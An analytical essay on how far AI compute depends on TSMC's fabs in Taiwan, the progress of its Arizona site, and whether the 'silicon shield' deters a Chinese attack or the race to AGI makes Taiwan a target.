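# Taiwan and TSMC in the race to AGI: silicon shield or single point of failure

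## How far AI depends on chips made in Taiwan

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people off the coast of China. The People's Republic of China claims the island, though it has never governed it, and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, but it sells the island weapons and leaves open whether American forces would defend it.

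Taiwan is home to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). Its factories, or fabs, make nearly all the chips that train and run the most advanced AI models. American and Chinese companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and they need compute, the computing power to train and run models. Some observers think the world's need for these chips protects Taiwan, while others think it makes the island a target. Both views depend on how much compute the world would lose if the supply stopped, and how soon anyone could replace it.

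### From a design in California to a server

American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, according to *AI chip production*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. None of the three companies owns a fab. They send their designs to TSMC, which builds up the circuits layer by layer on silicon wafers over several months, mostly in Taiwan. Each generation of the manufacturing process, or node, has a label such as N5, N3 or N2. The numbers no longer refer to a length in nanometres, but a lower number still means smaller transistors and more computing for the same electricity.

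TSMC then cuts the wafer into separate processors, called dies. A die calculates faster than ordinary memory can send it data, so for useful AI work it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's HBM, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest.

Advanced packaging joins the dies and the memory into one chip. TSMC's main method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places them side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin layer of wiring with short, dense connections. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes CoWoS capacity as a critical chokepoint because conventional packaging cannot reach the density that modern AI chips need. TSMC does this work in Taiwan too, so memory from Korea is shipped there for packaging. Contract manufacturers then build the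 finished chips into servers. Taiwanese firms such as Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Quanta lead this business, but they also run plants in Mexico and the United States, and assembly is much easier to move than the earlier steps.

AI therefore depends on Taiwan for wafer fabrication and packaging, although memory costs more. Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares* attributes 63 percent of component spending on AI chips to memory, about 15 percent to packaging and 13 to 14 percent to the logic dies. Component spending was roughly $52 billion in 2025, so chip designers spent something like $15 billion on the two steps that TSMC performs. That sum understates how much depends on Taiwan, because data centres that cost far more would stand empty without those steps.

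### TSMC's position in 2026

TSMC's revenue was $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. N2 provided 8 percent of wafer revenue, N3 33 percent, N5 28 percent and N7 10 percent, according to *台积电法说会*, Zhang's (2026) transcript of the October earnings call for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. N2's share had been 3 percent a quarter earlier. High-performance computing accounted for 68 percent of total revenue, but this overstates AI's share because the category includes many processors besides AI accelerators. Customers in North America provided 79 percent of revenue, according to Zhang's report on the same results, *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期*.

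To keep up with demand, TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget in July from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Advanced processes take 70 to 80 percent of the budget, and packaging, testing and making masks (the stencils for the circuits) take 10 to 20 percent. Zhang counts about 20 fabs that TSMC is building or equipping at once, compared with the usual four or five.

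Taiwan is often said to make 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. *All-In on AI* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, repeats the figure without citing a source, saying that about 90 percent of the advanced logic chips AI requires are physically made in Taiwan. The figure most likely comes from a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which placed 92 percent of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres in Taiwan and the other 8 percent in South Korea. The report measured factory capacity in 2019, before ChatGPT and before TSMC had a fab in Arizona. It covered phone and laptop processors as well as AI chips, and the 10-nanometre threshold now includes several generations that are no longer the leading edge.

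More recent data support this but don't give a single percentage. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* attributes the vast majority of world capacity at 3 nanometres to TSMC. When Epoch AI tracks what the leading AI chip designers consume, it counts only TSMC's wafers under logic and only TSMC's CoWoS under packaging. TSMC's share of AI chips outside China is probably above 90 percent; within China, Huawei relies on the domestic foundry SMIC. Taiwan's share is somewhat lower than TSMC's because one of the company's fabs, in Arizona, also makes AI processors.

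### Whether Samsung or Intel could step in

Besides TSMC, only two companies outside China make logic chips near the leading edge. Samsung has fabs in South Korea and is building in Texas, where it agreed in 2025 to make a future AI chip for Tesla under a $16.5 billion contract. Intel began volume production of its 18A process in Arizona in late 2025, mainly for its own processors. Both are real alternatives for a customer who plans years ahead, but they would be much less useful in an emergency because each chip is designed for a specific manufacturing process. Moving to another foundry means redoing much of the physical design, running test chips, and waiting for the new supplier to raise its output.

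C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, estimated on the July call that the whole sequence takes about five years. He has an obvious interest in customers believing this. His estimate also covers a full partnership, including preparing the capacity, whereas Samsung and Intel already have some fabs running, and a customer in distress could accept a slower chip. A first substantial supply may take closer to two or three years. Even then, volume would be a problem, because neither rival keeps large leading-edge fabs idle. The research firm TrendForce put Samsung at about 7 percent of foundry revenue in late 2025, compared with about 71 percent for TSMC.

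Packaging may be easier to spread around. An analyst on the July call noted growing interest in EMIB-T, Intel's competing method, and Wei welcomed it, saying that TSMC's own packaging capacity is "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". This admission is more persuasive than the remark about milk because it goes against his interest. The shortage persists despite fast expansion. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, but Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* gives industry estimates of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, roughly a fivefold increase.

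### Arizona as a test of the single point of failure

A single point of failure is a part whose loss stops the whole system because nothing can replace it in time. Taiwan would no longer be one if fabs elsewhere could keep AI supplied with chips through a long interruption. TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, is the most serious attempt to make that possible. The company raised its planned investment there from $12 billion in 2020 to $40 billion in 2022, $65 billion in 2024, $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. Pressure from Washington and the January 2026 trade agreement between the United States and Taiwan contributed to this growth.

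These sums are commitments, so they are a poor guide to present output. The table separates plants that produce chips today from those that are under construction or planned.

| Part of the Arizona site | Process | Stage in late 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | N4 (part of the N5 family) | Producing | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | N3 | Building complete, tools going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
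| Third fab | N2 and A16 | Under construction since April 2025 | Around the end of the decade in the original plan; TSMC wants it sooner |
| Rest of the $165 billion plan: three more fabs and two packaging plants | N2 and later; packaging | Permits or planning at the start of 2026 | No firm public date |
| The July 2026 addition: probably four or more plants | N2 and later; packaging | Announced | No firm schedule |

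The Arizona fab now in operation seems to work well. In May 2026 the Stimson Center cited reports of high yields, meaning that a large share of the chips on each wafer are usable. Nvidia has had Blackwell processors made there since 2025. Costs are higher than in Taiwan, though TSMC discloses them only indirectly. According to the October transcript, TSMC's overseas fabs, including those in Japan, reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in the next several years. TSMC can afford that with a gross margin of about 66 percent, so cost is not what holds Arizona back.

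Time is the larger difficulty. AZ Big Media's *TSMC revenue jumps 40.8%, looks to secure more land in Arizona* (2025) covered TSMC's plans to bring N2 to Arizona faster, buy a second plot of land and develop an independent cluster of fabs. The N3 fab has moved slightly ahead of its earlier schedule. But when two analysts asked in July about the timetable for the new $100 billion, Wei said that it depended on the market and customers, and that there was no firm schedule.

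TSMC continues to introduce more advanced processes in Taiwan. N2 entered volume production in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung at the end of 2025, and TSMC expects its yearly N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. The next node, A14, should reach volume production in 2028. Arizona will begin making N3 chips almost two years after Taiwan began making N2. TSMC also plans to build 13 advanced and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years, but only five or six abroad. Under these plans, most of TSMC's advanced capacity would remain in Taiwan even if the Arizona site were very successful.

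Packaging is the weakest part of the American supply chain. Live in the Future, a technology blog, reports that chips made in Arizona go to Taiwan for packaging. The blog is not a strong source, but its claim is consistent with the fact that AI processors need CoWoS packaging and TSMC has no packaging plant running in Arizona. As long as this lasts, an interruption in Taiwan would also leave AI processors made in Phoenix unpackaged, unless Intel or another packager could take them quickly. In October 2026, Wallstreetcn reported that TSMC had given the American foundry GlobalFoundries a $2 billion order for silicon interposers, a key part of CoWoS that would be made in the United States for the first time. A packager would still have to mount the dies and memory on the interposers.

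Besides its work in Arizona, TSMC is considering working with Terafab, Elon Musk's project for a large chip factory in Texas, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). Wei told investors that the talks were still open and that TSMC would have to operate any such plant. The project has not yet added any capacity outside Taiwan.

On present evidence, Taiwan is a single point of failure for the supply of new AI chips, but not for AI as a whole, because the chips already in data centres would keep working. Production in Arizona could partly remove this dependence once it includes both N3 wafers and packaging, which could happen in late 2027 at the earliest and more likely towards the end of the decade. How that would affect deterrence is a separate question.

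### What Taiwan needs from abroad

Taiwan could not make these chips alone either. The most advanced nodes require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a wafer, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. The machines need regular parts and service from ASML, so even undamaged fabs would gradually lose output if it withdrew support. ASML is also a single point of failure, though a slower one, because the machines already installed would keep running for some time.

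Energy is a more immediate weakness. Taiwan imports well over 90 percent of its energy, and it shut down its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. Natural gas, which arrives by ship, generates close to half of the island's electricity, and stored gas lasts roughly two weeks at most. Fabs need constant power, and even a short outage can ruin the wafers in process. A blockade could therefore halt chip production without any attack on the fabs.

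Supplies of materials can also be disrupted. The Stimson Center notes that Chinese companies supply almost all of the world's gallium and germanium, and that Chinese exports of germanium to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. Chipmakers also need helium, and the war in Iran forced Qatar, which produces 34 percent of the world's supply, to stop production in 2026. TSMC still reported record profits that autumn, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). This suggests that the industry can absorb the loss of one input for some months. The loss of Taiwan's own fabs would be much harder to absorb because the industry lacks other suppliers and stocks.

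### A year without new chips

Most of the world's AI computing power is very new. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. If sales had always grown at this rate and no chip ever left service, the installed stock would equal about 13 months of sales at the current rate (one year divided by the natural logarithm of 2.5, or 0.916).

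Suppose the stock of AI compute is 100 units today and would grow to 250 in a normal year. If all sales stopped today, the stock after a year would still be 100, or 40 percent of what it would have been. If a tenth of current supply survived, perhaps because some fabs and packaging lines outside Taiwan kept working, the share would be 44 percent, since current sales run at about 92 units a year and a tenth of that adds about 9 units. This small surviving supply would therefore help very little in the first year. The length of the cutoff matters far more. If all sales stopped, the share would be about 63 percent after six months and 16 percent after two years.

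The result depends on the growth rate. Epoch AI reports roughly sixfold growth in 2023 and some signs of a further slowdown since 2024. These signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. If sales only doubled each year, a year's cutoff would leave 50 percent instead of 40. The assumption that no chips retire matters less than it may seem, because old chips make up a small part of the stock and their owners would have good reason to keep them running in a shortage. Chips already on their way to customers would also reduce the effect of a cutoff in the first weeks.

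The measure may understate the loss because it counts raw arithmetic operations, and newer chips are better at running AI agents than their operation counts suggest. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. If new chips accounted for all of that growth, a year without them would leave about 22 percent of the expected capacity for agents.

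Algorithmic progress would offset some of the lost chip supply. Researchers keep finding ways to get better models from the same hardware, and they would continue during a cutoff, probably with more urgency. The size of this offset is uncertain because the research itself uses a great deal of compute for experiments. The calculation also treats the world's chips as one pool, but a cutoff would affect developers unequally. A company that had just filled its data centres would be in a much better position than one still waiting for delivery, and Chinese developers that use domestic chips would lose less of their new supply than American developers.

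## The silicon shield argument, premise by premise

The silicon shield is the claim that the world's need for Taiwan's chips deters China from attacking, or leads others to defend the island. Craig Addison, a Hong Kong journalist who had edited an electronics trade magazine, coined the term. In *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000), he argued that an attack would cut off much of the world's supply of computers and networking equipment and wipe trillions of dollars off technology shares. He compared Taiwan's chips to Kuwait's oil, which he thought the United States had fought the 1991 Gulf War mainly to protect. He called American action to defend Taiwan "highly probable" in that article and "certain" in the Taipei Times in May 2001.

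Addison combined two independent claims: China holds back because a war would damage its own economy (the cost mechanism), and the United States defends Taiwan because American companies need its products (the rescue mechanism). The article relied mostly on the rescue mechanism, since nearly all the losses it described fell on American, Japanese and European firms. Hsieh (2019) presents both mechanisms side by side in a summary of Addison's 2001 book *Silicon Shield* and a later documentary.

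A simple inequality helps to tell them apart from military deterrence. Suppose Beijing attacks only if

p × V − C > W

where p is the chance of success, V the value Beijing places on controlling Taiwan, C the cost of the war, and W the value of continuing to wait. Armed forces lower p by making an attack likely to fail, and raise C through the losses they inflict. The cost mechanism raises C without any soldiers. The rescue mechanism has no force of its own: it makes American forces more likely to join the war, and any deterrent effect then depends on their strength. If China came to believe that it could beat the US Navy, America's need for chips would deter it much less.

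### Whether China still needs the chips

The cost mechanism assumes that China would lose something valuable if Taiwan's fabs were lost, but export controls have already cut China off from part of what they make. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson 2023) describes the restrictions the United States imposed in October 2022 on selling China advanced chips and the machinery and expertise for making them. TSMC has to follow these controls because its fabs use American technology, and in 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own control list. A war would therefore deprive China of far fewer of the best AI chips than it would the United States.

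But AI processors are a small part of the chips China buys. It imported more than $100 billion worth of Taiwanese chips in 2021. According to *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), domestic factories made only 6 percent of the semiconductors China used in 2020. Chinese chipmaking has grown since then, and Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts China's share of world capacity for mature and older chips at 32 percent. In its war scenario, China keeps those chips at home. Chinese manufacturers end up about 30 percent short of chips, while output in chip-using industries outside China falls by 65 to 75 percent. China would still suffer, but its rivals would suffer more, which weakens the argument that the chip supply deters China.

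Export controls may also have changed what China expects to gain from peace. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) discusses political scientist Dale Copeland's theory that trade prevents war only while leaders expect the trade to continue. A government risks less by fighting if it expects to lose access to chips anyway.

China has other economic reasons to avoid a war. Nearly $1.3 trillion of its trade passes through the Taiwan Strait, including 58 percent of its seaborne imports in 2024, according to a think-tank study reported in IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026). Beijing might avoid a war to protect its oil and ore deliveries even if TSMC did not exist.

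### What would remain of the fabs

The shield also depends on China being unable to seize the fabs and run them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in August 2022 that an invasion would leave them "non-operable" (Taipei Times, 2022). Liu had an interest in saying so, but people with no stake in TSMC agree. In *Taiwan*, Collins, Erickson and Pottinger (2024) expect that even fabs captured intact would be hard to run without steady electricity, software updates, foreign parts and chemicals, and the many engineers who would probably flee.

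Pham and Scholten think this dependence on outsiders is the real deterrent. They argue that China would have a good reason to invade if TSMC could make leading-edge chips with Taiwanese inputs alone. TSMC cannot, because production depends on ASML's lithography machines, Japanese chemicals and American design software. Bloomberg News reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that ASML could also remotely disable its EUV machines in Taiwan. China might get some older fabs running again, however, because they use equipment that Chinese engineers already know well.

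### The "broken nest" proposal

McKinney and Harris wanted to turn likely damage into a deliberate threat. They thought China could probably conquer Taiwan even if American forces intervened, so they sought a deterrent that did not depend on a war between great powers. They proposed that the United States and Taiwan prepare to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded, perhaps through an automatic mechanism so that Beijing could not count on Taipei backing down. Allies would offer refuge to chip engineers. Taiwan could also threaten missile strikes on Chinese fabs, including SMIC's plant in Shanghai. As a precedent, they cited Sweden's threat to destroy its own iron mines if Nazi Germany invaded. To reassure Beijing and keep waiting tolerable, Washington would also make clear that it does not support independence for Taiwan.

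Taiwanese officials objected to the idea of destroying TSMC. Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, told legislators in October 2022 that there was no need to blow it up, because it could not produce advanced chips without foreign equipment. When an American congressman raised the possibility of demolition in 2023, the defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, replied that Taiwan's armed forces would not tolerate it. A rebuttal in The National Interest, *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, adds that Taiwan needs advanced chips for its own missiles, and recommends a chip embargo on China instead.

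Chen's objection seems the most damaging. Demolition adds to Beijing's losses only if the fabs would otherwise have survived and kept working. If that is unlikely, the threat deters very little, and Taiwan would still risk an automatic trigger firing by mistake.

### Whether the United States would fight for chips

A war would probably wreck the fabs, which supports the cost mechanism but weakens the case for rescue, because American forces could no longer save the supply of chips. Addison's comparison with Kuwait fails on this point because most of Kuwait's oil survived the war. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells in 1991, but crews put out the fires within the year, and most of the oil was still in the ground. Replacing wrecked fabs would take years. Chips therefore give Washington a strong reason to promise to defend Taiwan but a weaker one to keep that promise, and Beijing can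 see this. A blockade is the exception, because the fabs might survive it and breaking it could restore the supply.

Another objection is that the United States would care about Taiwan even without its chips. The journalist Julien Oeuillet called the silicon shield a myth in the Taipei Times, arguing that Washington wants to keep Beijing out because of the island's location and would want this even if Taiwan's economy were as small as Guam's. The history mostly supports him. General Douglas MacArthur compared the island to an unsinkable aircraft carrier in June 1950, and President Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the strait that month, decades before TSMC existed. But Truman had ruled out military aid to the island in January 1950, so its location did not guarantee American protection either. A president deciding whether to fight would weigh several interests, and chips could still matter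 in a close decision.

Some American analysts deny that chips should count at all in deciding whether to defend Taiwan. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, argues that a war with China would do far more harm than a loss of chips. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) makes the same argument, but Goldstein works for Defense Priorities, so these are not independent opinions. They also concern what the United States should do, whereas the shield depends on what Beijing expects it to do. Still, the debate gives Beijing reason to doubt that the United States would intervene. So does President Trump, who suggested during the 2024 campaign that Taiwan should pay for its defence and has since returned to the traditional ambiguity.

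### What a war or blockade would cost

Estimates of the economic damage run into trillions of dollars. A US government analysis from about 2022 put the cost of a blockade at up to $2.5 trillion. Bloomberg Economics modelled both a blockade and a war in January 2024, and MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024) gives the headline totals. Bloomberg Economics published a new war estimate in February 2026. Leonard's *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem*, published by Bloomberg in June 2026, covers the European Union's exposure, and TechNews' *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球，歐盟首年經損 2 兆美元* (2026) gives the corresponding global figure.

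| Estimate | Case | Loss to the world economy in a year |
|---|---|---|
| US government, about 2022 | Blockade | Up to $2.5 trillion |
| Bloomberg Economics, January 2024 | Blockade | $5 trillion, or 5 percent of GDP |
| Bloomberg Economics, January 2024 | War | $10 trillion, or 10.2 percent |
| Bloomberg Economics, February 2026 | War | $10.6 trillion, or 9.6 percent |
| Bloomberg, June 2026 | War | More than 8 percent |

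The February 2026 model combines chip shortages, lost trade and a financial shock. Its assumptions are that output in chip-using industries falls in line with chip supply, that trade between the United States and China stops completely, and that China and US allies impose heavy tariffs on each other. Taiwan's 40 percent loss of GDP is also an assumption, based on other modern wars. The modeled losses elsewhere are 23 percent of GDP in South Korea, 14.7 percent in Japan, 11 percent in China, 10.9 percent in the European Union and 6.6 percent in the United States.

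These figures could be too high, because Bloomberg Economics counts a full year even though it considers a war of a few months plausible, and because manufacturers might find substitutes or draw on stockpiles. They could also be too low, because the model leaves out nuclear weapons, attacks on the Chinese and American homelands, and a cutoff of Chinese minerals. It may also understate a crash in AI shares.

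Missing semiconductors were the largest single source of the loss in the 2024 study, according to The New American's *Taiwan War Would Reduce Global GDP by 10 Percent*. Their share can be roughly estimated from the methodology that accompanies The Columbian's *Xi Biden and the 10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*. In the war scenario, output falls by 85 percent in advanced electronics and by 62 percent in other chip-using industries. If output in all these industries fell to zero, the world's loss would rise from 10.2 to 14 percent of GDP. The last 15 to 38 percent of output therefore accounts for 3.8 points. If losses grow in proportion to lost output, each tenth of output accounts for at least one point, so chip shortages cause at least 6.2 of the 10.2 points, or about 60 percent.

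Many of those missing chips would be Korean, Japanese or Chinese. In the blockade scenario, only Taiwan's chips are missing, and output falls by at least 35 percent. By the same arithmetic, the loss of those chips accounts for at least 3.5 of the 5 points. Most of this damage comes from phones, cars and other ordinary goods that need chips, and relatively little from AI.

In Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026), Raymond Greene, who heads the de facto American embassy in Taipei, compared the possible economic cost of a Taiwan Strait conflict to that of the Second World War. Annual output is a poor measure of the harm that war did, but by that measure the claim is plausible. Collins and colleagues estimate that the wartime loss peaked at 6 percent of world GDP in 1944–45.

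### Whether Beijing counts the cost

A large C deters only a government that gives it weight. Matthew Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, doubts that the shield is enough because, he says, Chinese leaders do not behave in ways that look rational to people in democracies. The chapter he wrote with Collins and Erickson makes a more careful argument that does not depend on irrationality. They argue that Beijing sees power as zero-sum, so it might accept a severe loss if other countries lost as much and China ended up as the largest remaining chip producer. Michael Turton, a Taipei Times columnist quoted in Gatestone Institute's *Destroying Taiwan*, points out that China wanted the island long before TSMC made chips there.

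McKinney and Harris reply that China has other goals that a war would endanger, including economic modernisation by 2035 and stability at home. They also recall Mao Zedong telling Henry Kissinger in 1975 that Taiwan could wait a hundred years. Half a century of waiting does suggest that Beijing takes other considerations into account, though it doesn't show how much the economy counts among them. USIP's *Costly Conflict* concedes that nobody knows how much loss Xi Jinping would accept.

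The answer probably depends on what sets off the crisis. If Beijing thinks unification will remain possible later, W is high and even the prospect of moderate losses favours waiting. If Taiwan seemed about to declare independence, W would fall sharply, and Defense Priorities expects Beijing might then accept enormous losses. So chips are much better at deterring a war of opportunity than a war that Chinese leaders see as their last chance at unification.

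### Whether Arizona weakens the shield

Many Taiwanese worry that TSMC's American fabs will make their island less worth defending. The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of its term, which Taiwan's government calls impossible. The Stimson Center reports that the pressure to move production has reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States and raised doubts about the shield. Chinese state media encourage those doubts. Asia Times quotes a commentator in the Global Times telling Taiwan to "abandon illusions" about courting Washington through investment.

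The Stimson Center also gives the opposing argument, that shared projects on the scale of the January 2026 trade agreement could tie Washington more closely to the island. Under that agreement, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit. Goldstein also expects closer ties but dislikes the prospect, warning that the investment may come to look like a bribe.

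The Arizona plants, however, would still be there if Taiwan fell, so they give the United States a reason to defend Taiwan only to the extent that they depend on its engineers, research and packaging. That dependence is strong today but should weaken as the site becomes more self-sufficient, which is the declared purpose of building it. The US incentive to defend Taiwan for its chips will therefore probably weaken too, but slowly, because Arizona cannot replace much of Taiwan's output this decade.

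Chip production in Arizona hardly changes the economic harm a war would do to China. Chinese manufacturers would still lose Taiwanese chips, and the United States would control those made in Arizona. A slow decline in American dependence on Taiwan could even make an early attack less likely, because Beijing would expect less resistance if it waited.

### Why peace is weak evidence

China has not invaded Taiwan in the quarter-century since Addison's article, but it also did not invade in the half-century before, when Taiwan made few chips or none. McKinney and Harris (2024), in *Understanding the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait*, call China's past restraint "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. One was that China lacked the means for a quick conquest. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, attribute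 much of the restraint to the prospect of American intervention. When an attack would probably have failed anyway, we cannot infer from the peace how much chips added to deterrence.

A better test would be whether Chinese pressure rises as China's need for the chips falls. Military activity around Taiwan has increased since 2022, while export controls have been cutting China off from the best chips. But China's navy and air force have also been growing, and its relations with Taipei have worsened, so the cause remains unclear.

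Europe's gas trade with Russia is a case where economic deterrence failed. Russia supplied about 45 percent of the European Union's gas imports in 2021, and German governments had long hoped that mutual dependence would keep the peace, but Russia still invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

Pham and Scholten answer that Russia could redirect its energy exports with manageable disruption, whereas nobody can replace a chokepoint such as ASML. This is true of oil, which tankers can carry elsewhere, but much less true of gas, because the pipelines from Russia's main western fields led to Europe. Moscow had put at risk a gas trade it could not easily replace. Gazprom, the state gas company, lost most of its European market and in 2023 made its first annual loss in more than two decades.

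The comparison is limited because Russia sold gas and lost revenue, while China buys chips and would lose industrial production, which is harder to make up from state reserves. Europe also found other fuels within a year or two, and Collins and colleagues note that high-end chips have no such substitutes. The case is also weak evidence about whether other countries would rescue Taiwan, since Europe depended mainly on the attacker's exports rather than the victim's. But Europe, like China, was a dependent buyer, and it armed Ukraine and imposed sanctions even though Russia could cut off its gas. Russia and Europe both accepted large economic losses in 2022 for the sake of security.

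## Whether the AI race makes Taiwan a target

The race to AGI could give China a security reason to accept large losses too. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argued in August 2025 that the chips once thought to protect Taiwan may now invite an attack. In their account, the American lead in AI is narrow and depends on chips from Taiwan. Export controls keep the best of those chips from China, so China has less to lose if the fabs stop. Many American officials and technology executives say that AGI could give the first country to build it a decisive advantage. If Chinese leaders came to believe this and thought they were falling too far behind to recover, they might try to slow the United States down by cutting off its chips. Cutting them off would be less effective each year as TSMC's fabs in Arizona grow, although Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States can do without Taiwan's chip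 industry before 2030.

American dependence on Taiwan has, if anything, deepened. In *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (2026), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Sherry Hsiao notes that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 Taiwanese suppliers and that OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first in-house chip. There is also good evidence that China is short of compute. The head of Huawei's cloud business admitted the shortage in 2024, and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, had to delay a model because of it.

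What Chinese leaders believe about AGI is much less certain. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick concede that outsiders cannot tell whether Xi Jinping thinks it is near, and that Beijing may be betting that talk of AGI is hype. China has put much of its AI effort into practical uses such as robotics. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also expect politics to matter more than AI in any decision about Taiwan, and they list reasons for Beijing to be cautious, including a weak economy and corruption scandals in the armed forces. The AI gap between the United States and China may have narrowed as well. According to Hsiao, the Chinese model Kimi K3 alarmed Washington and Wall Street in July 2026. If China is a few months behind and catching up, it has little reason to risk a war over Taiwan.

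### Taking the fabs or stopping them

China could want to attack Taiwan to use its chip fabs or to deny them to the United States, even if nobody could use them afterwards. The argument that the AI race makes Taiwan a target depends mainly on denial, because China would probably struggle to run captured fabs.

The first of Hsiao's two objections is that Beijing wanted Taiwan long before large language models existed and would want it even without any economic benefit. This is true, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick agree. They claim only that the AI race could affect when China acts, which its long-standing desire for Taiwan does not determine.

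Her second objection is that China seems to be planning for a future without Taiwan's fabs. Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC. Hsiao reasons that a government hoping to seize the fabs would not be reducing its AI industry's dependence on them. This is a good argument against the capture motive but not the denial motive, because a country that no longer needs Taiwan's chips can destroy the supply with less harm to itself.

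The inequality used earlier for Beijing's decision, p × V − C > W, needs another term to include denial:

p × V + D − C > W

Here D is the value to China of stopping the American chip supply. The chance of conquest, p, does not multiply D, because the fabs would probably stop even if the invasion failed. Forces that can defeat a landing therefore do less to discourage an attack meant to stop the chip supply than one meant to conquer Taiwan, although they still raise C, China's losses from attacking. Fear of losing the AI race would also lower W, the value of waiting.

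Denial might not require an invasion. A blockade could stop the fabs by cutting off their fuel, or China could attack American AI projects directly. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence, a state that tries to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. A cyberattack would take far fewer resources than a war over Taiwan, and it could disable chips that are already running. If China thought it could do this reliably, it would have less reason to target the fabs.

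### Who would lose more compute

Advocates of MAIM expect a war over Taiwan to hurt the West's AI industry more than China's. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on LessWrong (a forum popular with AI safety researchers), questions this because China also gets much of its compute from Taiwan. In a war, the United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling, so it might keep its advantage.

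China depends on TSMC more than it may seem. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million dies for Huawei's Ascend AI processors, ordered by companies that hid Huawei's involvement. Chinese developers also rent foreign data centres equipped with Nvidia chips. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an older processor that TSMC makes.

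China's own output of AI chips is growing from a low base. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C processors in 2026, roughly double the number for 2025. But in December 2025, Chris McGuire, a former US official who studies export controls, estimated that all of Huawei's AI chips would provide only about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, down from 5 percent in 2025, because Huawei was growing more slowly than Nvidia.

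A rough calculation shows how a cutoff would affect each side. AI 2027, a fictional scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives American companies 70 percent of the world's compute in August 2027 and China 10 percent. Suppose the world starts with 100 units of compute, 70 of them American and 10 Chinese, and that compute normally grows 2.5-fold a year. McGuire's estimate, with a little added for other Chinese chipmakers, suggests that China makes about 3 percent of the world's new AI compute. The world would add 150 units in the first year, of which China would make about 4.5.

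| | At the start | After a normal year | After a year without Taiwan's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70 | 175 | 70 |
| China, if it also gets Taiwanese chips | 10 | 25 | 14.5 |
| China, with domestic chips only | 10 | 14.5 | 14.5 |

The United States would lose 105 units, or 60 percent of what it would otherwise have had, and China would lose at most 10.5 units, or 42 percent. The West would lose more by either measure, but the United States would still have nearly five times as much compute as China. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, suggested that China could draw roughly level by cutting the United States off from Taiwan. On these figures, China would not catch up until the fourth year, even if its output doubled annually and the United States received no new chips.

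Decoupling would strengthen the denial motive, as the last row of the table shows. If China used only domestic chips, the American lead would grow from 7:1 to about 12:1 in a normal year, and a cutoff would reduce it to about 5:1 without reducing China's chip supply. If regulators adopted the rule that Hsiao cites as evidence against an attack, it would make this kind of attack more attractive.

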